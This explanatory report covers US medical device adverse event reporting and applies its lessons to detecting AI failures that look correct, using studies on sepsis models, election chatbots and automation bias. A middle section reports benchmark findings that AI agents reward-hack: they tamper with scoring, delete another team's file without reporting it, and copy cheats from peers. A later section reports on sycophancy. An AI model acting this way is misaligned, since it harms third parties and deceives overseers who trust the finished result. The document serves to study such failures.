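# Lessons from medical device adverse event reporting for detecting AI failures

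## How medical device problems are reported to regulators

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that the device may have killed or seriously injured someone. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and patients, relatives, nurses and doctors may report voluntarily. The legal category of "device" includes heart valves, insulin pumps, hospital beds, glucose meters and some diagnostic software. The FDA receives over two million of these reports a year, according to its guide to the system, *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. With some exceptions, it publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

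An adverse event report tells a manufacturer or regulator that a product may have caused harm or malfunctioned. Collecting these reports is called passive surveillance because the regulator waits for people to notice problems and report them. Active surveillance is the systematic review of records of use and outcomes, whether or not anyone has complained. MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports, is built from passive surveillance, and researchers have had decades to work out what it misses. People who work on AI policy study it for that reason, since AI products also go wrong in ways their makers did not find before release.

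### Where the rules came from

The legal basis for this reporting is section 519 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. According to the FDA, the agency did not publish a rule implementing that section until September 1984, and from 13 December of that year manufacturers and importers had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

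But manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about, and most device failures happen away from the manufacturer. Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act in 1990. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005) describes the Act as a remedy for shortcomings in the 1976 law and a way to get more complete reporting. The Act extended the duty to report to distributors and to hospitals and similar institutions, which the law calls "user facilities". Hospitals had to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, according to a later FDA notice.

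The current rule is Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 803). Most of its wording dates from February 2014. Distributors were part of the reporting chain in 1990, but now they only have to keep records of incidents.

### What makes an event reportable

Three outcomes trigger a manufacturer's duty. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the company must report when it has information reasonably suggesting that its device

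- may have caused or contributed to a death,
- may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, or
- malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently damages the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such damage. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label.

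The threshold for suspicion is low. Nobody has to establish that the device was at fault, and a company may file a report while denying that its product contributed to the harm. Under the regulation, "caused or contributed" covers failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labeling and user error. If a nurse types 20 where the prescription calls for 2 and the patient suffers a serious injury, the event is reportable even though the pump correctly delivered the dose entered. Including user error makes sense because mistakes caused by a poorly designed keypad will at first look like carelessness by nurses.

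User error must be reported only when someone dies or is seriously injured. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, must be reported only if the device itself malfunctioned. If a nurse enters the wrong rate on a device and corrects it a minute later, before the patient is harmed, no one has to report the error.

### One event, from the bedside to the FDA

In an invented case, a nurse sets an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a chosen rate, to give an opioid painkiller at 2 milliliters an hour. The pump delivers 20 milliliters an hour instead. The patient's breathing slows almost to a stop, the staff give an antidote, and the patient recovers. The episode threatened the patient's life, so it counts as a serious injury.

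The nurse has no personal legal duty to report but may send the FDA a voluntary report through MedWatch, the agency's program for health professionals and the public. A hospital legally "becomes aware" of an event when medical personnel who work for it obtain the information, so its deadline runs from when the nurse learns of the event, even if the risk manager hears about it later. The hospital then has 10 work days to report, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*.

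Because the patient lived, the hospital sends its report to the pump's manufacturer. It reports directly to the FDA only if it cannot identify the manufacturer. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to report to both.

If the nurse had seen the drug running too fast and stopped the pump in time, the hospital would not have had to report the malfunction to anyone, although the FDA invites voluntary reports. Doctors' offices are exempt from mandatory reporting because the definition of a user facility excludes them.

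The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, starting when it receives information "from any source", according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the online edition of the same code. The source can be a letter from the hospital or a remark to a sales representative, because the knowledge of any employee counts as the company's knowledge.

The limit drops to 5 work days if the FDA has asked the company for faster reports. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* sets the same limit for events that require remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health. This would apply if engineers traced the overdose to a software fault in every pump of that model. The regulation provides that a company may become aware of such a risk "from any information, including any trend analysis",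 so a manager who spots a pattern across many minor complaints can also trigger the 5-day limit. A manufacturer is well placed to find such a pattern because it receives complaints from every hospital that uses the pump, while each hospital sees only its own.

With the importers' duties added from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the whole scheme looks like this:

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Time limit |
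|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA, if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure | 30 calendar days; 5 work days in urgent cases or at the FDA's request |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer (FDA if the maker is unknown) | No duty | 10 work days |
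| Health professional, patient, relative | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA | None |

### What a report contains and where it goes

According to the FDA's coding instructions, manufacturers must file electronically, but hospitals may still use paper. The report on the pump would give the date of the event and its type (death, serious injury or malfunction). It would identify the pump by brand, model, lot number and unique device identifier, and give the patient's age, sex and weight and what happened to them. One set of codes describes what went wrong with the device, and another describes the effect on the patient. The reporter describes the event in one narrative field, and the manufacturer adds its evaluation in another. Other fields record who was operating the device, whether the manufacturer could examine it, and whether the company took remedial action. FDA's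 *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes each field and states that the public record omits any field the submitter left empty.

The device codes come from a fixed list of several hundred. Many describe physical faults such as breaks, leaks and dead batteries, but reports of wrong information are also common. In one tally by problem code from openFDA, the agency's public data service, incorrect or imprecise readings ranked second with 156,996 reports, behind implants that failed to bond with bone.

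Before publishing a report, the FDA deletes trade secrets, personal details, and anything that identifies the reporter or the hospital. This protects people who come forward, but it also means that outside readers often cannot tell whether ten similar reports came from ten hospitals or from one.

FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the page where anyone can download the database, explains that a single event can produce four records because each source reporting it gets its own. In the pump case there might be two, one for the nurse's voluntary report and one for the manufacturer's mandatory report.

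Report counts can also understate the number of events, because the FDA lets some companies put many events into one summary report. An "alternative summary reporting" program that began in 1997 allowed manufacturers to send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and those spreadsheet reports are still not in MAUDE. The FDA announced the end of the program in 2019, but Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in the medical journal The BMJ that found summary reporting continuing under exemptions the FDA never made public.

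MAUDE's bulk files held 23.6 million master records through the end of 2025. Most people use MAUDE through a search page, which covers the last ten years and, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, returns at most 500 results per search. Anyone studying a common device in depth has to download the bulk files.

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products, including MAUDE. The FDA's announcement scheduled the switch from MAUDE for May, but the agency's *eMDR System Enhancements* scheduled the move of electronic device reporting for 27 July, with no change to the submission format or address. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using MAUDE in mid-August.

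The new system could be a real improvement for outside researchers, though they will still be able to search only the reports people have submitted. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for manufacturers, it would include device reports going back to 1986 and built-in charts if the device side follows the pattern of the drug side. According to the same briefing, AEMS does not change the duty to report. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's running list of device notices, lists updated problem codes in August and no amendment to Part 803 through late November.

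### What the FDA can do with a report, and what it cannot conclude

The FDA reviews every report it receives. It can ask the company for more information, and the company must send supplements as it learns more. The FDA can also warn hospitals and the public. On 5 October 2026, for example, its list of notices included a recall of tubing sets for the Alaris infusion pump, and on 20 October it included an early alert about ready-made hospital kits that contained the same tubing. A company may also find a fault itself, without an adverse event report. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* still requires it to tell the FDA about any correction or removal it makes to reduce a health risk, and this can also lead to a notice.

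Recalls are usually voluntary, meaning the company carries them out before anyone forces it to. If the company refuses, the FDA may order a recall, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

Someone first has to notice that a problem exists. One report of a pump running fast could reflect a faulty pump, a typing error or a misread prescription. Thirty reports about the same model in a month might be a signal, which is a pattern in the data that suggests a new or increased risk and warrants investigation. A signal does not prove what caused the problem. The FDA similarly cautions that submitting a single report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the harm.

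The FDA warns against using MAUDE data to work out how often a device fails, to judge whether failures are rising or falling, or to compare devices. It gives four reasons: people do not report every event, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

That last gap is the missing denominator, the number of uses or users against which to count failures. Suppose one pump has 40 reports and a rival has 10. If hospitals ran the first pump 100,000 times and the second 5,000 times, the second fails five times as often (0.2% of uses against 0.04%), even though it looks four times safer in the database. The same problem affects comparisons over time. MAUDE's files contain 53,114 device entries for 2000 and 2,888,001 for 2025, more than fifty times as many. It is impossible to tell from the entries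 alone whether devices became more dangerous or hospitals simply used more of them and reported problems more diligently.

### Why AI researchers look at this system

Despite these defects, regulators keep collecting reports because testing before sale does not find every problem. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* covers research in the medical journal JAMA, which found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade later had serious recalls. The recalled devices shared no consistent characteristics, so it is hard to see how reviewers could have identified them in advance.

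AI systems share this difficulty. A developer, the organization that builds a model, tests it on the tasks and users it expects. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, then puts the model into a product and adds its own instructions and data, and the public makes requests that neither organization foresaw. Some failures will appear only in that setting, and some will be too rare for any one deployer to recognize as a pattern. The two roles correspond fairly well to those in device law. The developer is like the pump manufacturer, which can in principle hear from every site, and the deployer is like the hospital, which is close to the event but sees only its own cases.

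The parallel with AI is weaker at the first step. Under Part 803, the deadline for reporting an individual event runs from the day somebody at the hospital or company becomes aware of it. In the pump case, that took minutes because a nurse saw a patient nearly stop breathing. If an AI system had instead put a wrong but believable dose into the patient's chart, the nurse might have followed it without noticing anything wrong, and no reporting deadline would have started.

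## AI failures that look like correct output

A plausible-looking failure is a wrong or harmful AI output that the person receiving it has no evident reason to doubt. For example, if an AI system enters a wrong but believable dose in a patient's chart, the nurse sees nothing on the screen that distinguishes it from a correct dose.

The definition excludes much of what people call AI failure, including visible breakdowns, harmless errors and deliberate misuse. When a chatbot crashes, refuses a reasonable request or returns gibberish, the user can see that it has failed and can try again or complain. A harmless error may look as convincing as a harmful one, and the difference depends on how the output is used. A film fan loses nothing by getting the wrong release year, but the same error in a court filing could make someone lose a case. In deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster asking for a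 convincing letter from a bank, the output is what the user wanted, and the harm comes from the user's plan.

Misuse is harder to distinguish from failure when the malicious person is not the user. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six leading models on US election questions, cites earlier research on how hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting subjects where reliable information is scarce. A voter who receives a planted falsehood has not misused the chatbot and cannot tell that the falsehood was planted, so for that voter it is a plausible-looking failure.

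### How often users raise no objection

Nobody has a full count of these failures. The closest is *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of trouble. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, so a company that waits for complaints or angry messages would miss most failures.

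Failures that are "invisible" in this sense include more than plausible-looking answers. In the most common pattern, the user left, and some of those users surely saw that the answer was bad and gave up. Two other common patterns are much better examples of failures that look like correct output. In one, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In the other, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user does not object. Most of the conversations also consisted of a single message, which gave users little chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

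Those chats came from old models, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the same prompts to four newer ones. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the share of invisible failures was almost bound to be high because no user was present to react to the new answers.

How often users notice AI failures depends on their experience with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) compared users by how skillfully they worked with AI. Among the least fluent, 24% of conversations failed, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most fluent, 64% failed, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 21 of every 100 conversations for the least fluent users and 14 for the most fluent. Visible failures differed much more, at about 3.5 per 100 for the least fluent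 and 50 for the most fluent. Part of this gap may come from how the study defines its terms, since pushing back on an answer is one of the behaviors it links to fluency and is also what makes a failure visible. Even so, a complaints inbox would contain mostly problems reported by skilled users and very few from beginners.

### Answers the user cannot check

People mostly ask AI systems about things they do not know. A voter who asks how to return a mail ballot cannot tell whether the answer gives this year's rule or the last election's, because the system would state either one just as fluently. If the voter follows the old rule, an official may reject the ballot weeks later.

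In early 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others put common voter questions to five AI models. A majority of testers judged about half of the 130 rated answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. The sample was small, and those models are long out of date. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI and found that accuracy was improving, but answers to common questions were still incomplete and inconsistent.

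Incomplete answers may be a worse problem than false ones. Some people will be suspicious if a chatbot tells them to vote by text, but a correct explanation of how to request a mail ballot that omits the deadline contains no false sentence to alert them. Voting rules also vary by state and often by county, as ISD notes, and they change between elections, so an answer can become wrong even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

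Measuring the error rate is also difficult. The 2024 testers reached the models through the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the chatbot websites. A company can fairly object that voters never saw the tested answers. But testing only the website would miss the products that other businesses build on the developer interface. An error rate applies to one deployment, meaning one AI system in use in a particular product, organization and group of users. To find out how much the answers differ, testers would have to put the same questions to both the website and the developer interface on the same day.

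Professionals, like voters, may fail to catch such errors. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this problem. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

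| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants were trained to read this kind of image and had it in front of them, yet even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment does not give a rate for hospitals, where a real product might be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. People checking its output would then have fewer errors to catch, but they would probably also be less vigilant.

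A second 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, covers a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. According to the review, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to the odds), while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't reliably prevent this, since explanations sometimes raised trust in wrong recommendations.

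Doctors may pass over good AI advice as well as follow bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest gain. Doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad, and urging them to be more skeptical would not fix that.

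### Harm that falls on someone else

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, usually returns a finished job, and the user checks whether it was done. If the agent did the job by damaging something that belongs to someone else, the user still sees a good result and has no reason to look further.

The security company Gray Swan measures one version of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up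 space in a store of software files that several teams shared. One agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer is a poor guide to the rate, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. A business that switches models could get several times as much cheating while the finished jobs look the same.

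Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. They also include all cheating, even some that an attentive user would catch. But they do show that models now on the market differ by a factor of almost 80 on the same test, and that a tester who can see what an agent did along the way can count failures that aren't visible in the finished work.

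Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

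This kind of cheating looks plausible almost by definition, because it is meant to pass the check that people rely on. It can also spread, so thirty cheats in a network of agents may all be copies of one, and counting them may not give thirty independent pieces of evidence, as overdoses from thirty separately built pumps would about the pump's design. Catching the original cheat does not reliably stop the copying, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

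### A hundred patients at 80%

Sometimes checking each answer against its known outcome would not reveal a fault in any of them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a diagnostic tool assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. Thirty of them have it, not the roughly 80 that the estimates imply.

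If a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease and only 30 are ill, the tool is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it. Each of the 70 healthy patients is consistent with the prediction, which left a 20% chance of no disease. If 80% were the right figure and the patients' illnesses were independent of one another, about 80 of the 100 would be ill. The standard deviation, the usual size of a chance departure from that number, would be √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 patients. Thirty is 12.5 standard deviations below 80, which rules out bad luck.

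A diagnostic tool is miscalibrated when its probabilities do not match how often the condition occurs. Detecting this takes a large enough group of patients. Suppose a tool gives each of a hundred patients an 80% chance of being ill, but far fewer than 80 are. A doctor who sees three of them, one of whom is ill, has little reason to complain, because even if the 80% figure were correct, one or none of the three would be ill about 10% of the time (0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104). If the hundred patients are spread over thirty-odd doctors, perhaps none of them will have a reason to write to the manufacturer.

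The legal term "malfunction" doesn't fit this kind of failure well. If the label promised accurate probabilities, the tool has arguably malfunctioned. But an adverse event report describes an event with a date and usually a patient, and it is hard to say which of the 70 healthy patients would go on the form. Babic and colleagues, who examined the MAUDE reports on medical AI, also expect that many, perhaps most, problems with these devices are not serious enough to require a report.

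An AI tool can fail without malfunctioning in the legal sense, as in the following two cases. In one, emergency doctors find a triage tool useless and ignore it, but no one thinks to report it. In the other, a tool expresses diabetes risk as log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. An 80% risk appears as ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The number is correct, but a doctor who does not use logarithms every day could easily mistake it for a small risk.

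### Drift

A tool that was well calibrated at release can become miscalibrated through drift, which is a later change in patients or conditions that makes its outputs less accurate. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease, and then a vaccine halves that share. An unchanged tool will still estimate a 20% chance of disease for these patients, when the correct figure is now 10%, and its new predictions will look just like the old ones.

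Babic and colleagues distinguish concept drift from covariate shift. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between what the tool measures and what it predicts, as with the vaccine. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients while that relationship stays the same. Their example is a glucose monitor developed on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Even if both groups had the same risk of diabetes, the tool could do worse on the older men because it had little data on people like them.

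A change in a device's training data or conditions of use doesn't count as an adverse event, so the FDA's system has no place to report it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes of either kind. They concede that conditions of use can change without the manufacturer knowing.

### The sepsis model

Hospitals have already experienced this kind of failure on a large scale. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

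The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model like Epic's is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients. The meta-analysis, which combined studies covering 922,754 people, found 0.65.

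In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's researchers attributed the discrepancy with Epic's results to different definitions of sepsis onset, not to a miscalculation by Epic. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Judging an output wrong requires a definition of the correct output, and for sepsis the choice of definition alone can change a model's rating from fairly good to poor.

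The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected. Staff on the ward would not recognize this as a fault, and a patient the model missed looks like a patient who got worse, as sepsis patients often do. Researchers needed thousands of records to see the problem.

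Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. It outperformed the original at all four. The table shows the results when the researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

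| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This model is much better, but at Michigan it still flagged nearly seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. A hospital that used Emory's threshold on Michigan's patients would miss far more than 40% of cases, and no individual score would look odd. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version.

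A high AUC does not rule out misleading probabilities, because the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks patients by risk. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill. A tool that gave the ill patients a 90% chance of disease and the healthy ones 75% would score a perfect 1, while rating 70 healthy people as probably ill.

### Two hard cases

A tool that is right on average but wrong for a subgroup is an edge case for the definition. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 300 turn out to have it. In one group of 900 patients, 225 (25%) have the disease, while in the other group of 100, 75 (75%) do. For the smaller group, 30% is a dangerous underestimate. It is also a plausible-looking failure, because a doctor has no evident reason to doubt it and the tool's good overall record is a reason to trust it.

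The definition needs a limit, because anyone can divide patients into groups until the tool is wrong about one of them. The 300 people who turned out to be ill are a group too, and for them the right answer was 100%. A sensible limit is that a group counts if somebody could have identified its members at the time of the prediction and if the correct figure would have changed what the doctor did. This rules out "people who later proved to be ill", but groups defined by age, sex or skin tone can qualify. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer tool that would clearly meet the definition, because it relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin and so more often flags harmless moles on pale patients as cancer.

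Finding these failures takes a lot of data. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. But MetroHealth's 103,818 encounters included only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. A hospital with so few cases could miss a substantial difference in accuracy, or find one that was only due to chance.

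Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or praise them, is even harder to detect because users like it. User satisfaction therefore cannot be the test of whether an output failed. Praising a mediocre birthday poem is at worst a harmless error, but agreeing with a man who has decided that his chest pain is heartburn would reassure him and could kill him.

Some questions, such as whether to quit a job, have no answer key. One way to check a model's advice on them is to present the same facts twice, once from a user who is keen to quit and once from a user who wants to stay. If the model tells both users they are right, its advice depends on what the user wants, and at least one of them has received bad advice. Neither user can tell, because each sees only one conversation.

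A 2026 simulation, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ran 1,273 medical exam cases with known answers through six models, with and without simulated patients who held biased beliefs about their condition. Diagnostic accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the patient was biased. Moving from a single question to an ordinary conversation had changed accuracy by at most six percentage points, so the patients' beliefs accounted for most of the drop.

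Some users recognize flattery and complain about it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts, classes 328 (9.1%) as sycophancy. These complaints come from people who noticed the flattery and were annoyed enough to post about it, so they probably exclude users who enjoyed it and took the advice.

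## Underreporting and late reporting

Underreporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the body meant to receive them. Every collection of complaints omits failures that nobody noticed, and medical device regulators also miss some of the rest. Before the FDA hears about a faulty pump, someone has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the pump, and tell someone outside the hospital, usually the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to tell the FDA. Events can go unreported at any of these steps.

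### Four steps, multiplied together

The share of events that reaches the regulator is the product of four probabilities. Each applies only to the events that survived the step before:

P(reaches regulator) = P(noticed) × P(linked to the product) × P(reported outside the organization) × P(passed on to the regulator)

If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, only about 41% of events reach the regulator (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). This share also cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If people notice only 10% of failures, the regulator cannot learn of more than 10%, however strict the reporting law is.

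Researchers know much more about the last two steps than about the first two. A filed report leaves a record, and the people on a phone call may remember it, but an event that nobody noticed leaves nothing to count. Most available figures therefore start from events that someone had already noticed, so they understate the total loss.

CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, an article from a Washington think tank, cites 2008 data on the early steps of reporting. In a sample of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, hospitals' own incident reporting systems captured an estimated 14% of adverse events. This figure covers all adverse events, so the share for devices could be higher or lower. But if the device share is near 14%, hospitals' systems miss most device events before the question of telling a manufacturer or the FDA comes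 up.

### The GAO's survey of hospitals

The fullest count of the later steps comes from *Medical Devices* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about 10 kinds of device and asked staff to describe the most significant problems they had met with those devices during 1984.

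The staff described 1,176 problems. About 9% of these had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

| Stage | Share of problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff knew of the problem | 100% | 1,176 |
| Hospital told anyone outside | 51% | 600 |
| FDA received a report | 1% | 12 |

(Readers who look up the 1986 report will find a scan in which the 51% looks like 61%. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), a summary of later testimony, gives 51% for reports to manufacturers, and the 1986 text itself describes reporting as cut in half at the source.)

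Hospitals reported about half of the problems in the table to someone outside, but only about one in fifty of those reached the FDA (1% divided by 51%). Most of the outside reports went to manufacturers and distributors, and 83% of them were oral, so many may never have been written down.

Hospitals were no more likely to report a device problem when it had injured a patient, and staff reported fewer than half of such problems to anyone outside the hospital. They were more likely to report a problem that they blamed on the manufacturer, such as a design flaw, than one they blamed on the user. A warranty or service contract also made a report more likely. The reports that manufacturers received therefore overrepresented broken equipment that someone other than the hospital would pay to repair.

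Hospitals took their own steps to prevent 86% of the problems from recurring, most often by repairing or replacing a part. This was sensible for each hospital, but it left other hospitals with the same pump to discover the fault for themselves.

The survey is a limited guide to the present. It relies on what staff remembered, and many of the 1,176 problems were minor enough that today's rules would not require a report. It also describes 1984, and the FDA's reporting rule for manufacturers took effect only that December. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, implied in its comments that the new rule would solve many of the problems the GAO had found. The GAO expected only a slight improvement, because manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about, and hospitals still had no duty to tell them. Congress gave hospitals that duty in 1990.

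### Who reports today

Reporting laws now bring the FDA over two million reports a year, but very few come directly from hospitals. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of MAUDE which found that manufacturers submit 96.5% of US reports, health care facilities about 0.5%, and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. These figures understate hospitals' contribution, because US law requires hospitals to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, so a manufacturer's report may well have started with a nurse.

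Israel has a smaller reporting system that borrows from US and European models. Its Ministry of Health received 406 reports in 2013 and 874 in 2024, including safety notices issued by manufacturers. The United States has roughly 35 times as many people and receives over 2,000 times as many reports. Differences in the rules explain some of that gap. Israel passed a Medical Devices Act in 2012, but the act has not yet come into force, and companies report because their licenses require them to.

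As in the US, most Israeli reports come from industry. The companies that register devices for sale, mostly importers and distributors, sent 70% to 80% of them. Reports passed on by other parts of the ministry, which typically start in hospitals and clinics, made up 3.3% to 8.6%.

The mix of reported events also differs. In Israel, 8.5% of the adverse events reported in 2024 were malfunctions and 89.1% were injuries, whereas malfunctions make up 65.3% of reports in MAUDE. Mishali and colleagues suggest that Israelis may seldom report malfunctions that hurt nobody, or that the ministry may classify as injuries some events that the FDA would call malfunctions. If the first explanation is right, Israel is losing most reports of near misses, which could prevent injuries.

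Reporting also depends on how busy staff are. Israeli reports fell in 2020 and 2024, and Mishali and colleagues suggest the pandemic and the war that began in October 2023 were likely reasons. Hospitals postponed routine operations in both periods, so there may have been fewer failures to report, but overworked staff may also have reported a smaller share of them. The ministry's database doesn't count device use, so it can't be used to separate these two explanations.

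*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 survey studies of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and students. It found that 45% of respondents had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and 17% had ever reported one (95% confidence interval 12% to 24%).

The paper states that about 28% of those who encountered an event failed to report it. This is a mistake, because 28 is the difference between the 45% who had encountered an event and the 17% who had reported one. If everyone who reported an event had also encountered one, then 28 of every 45 people who encountered an event, or 62%, never reported any. Even this figure understates the problem, because a nurse who saw ten events in a career and reported only one counts as someone who reports.

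Eighteen of the 19 studies took place in India, where the national device program began only in 2015, and the other took place in Saudi Arabia. Results also varied widely between hospitals. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about American or European hospitals, though it is better evidence that a national program can exist for years while most of the people it depends on never use it.

### What happens when a regulator recruits hospitals

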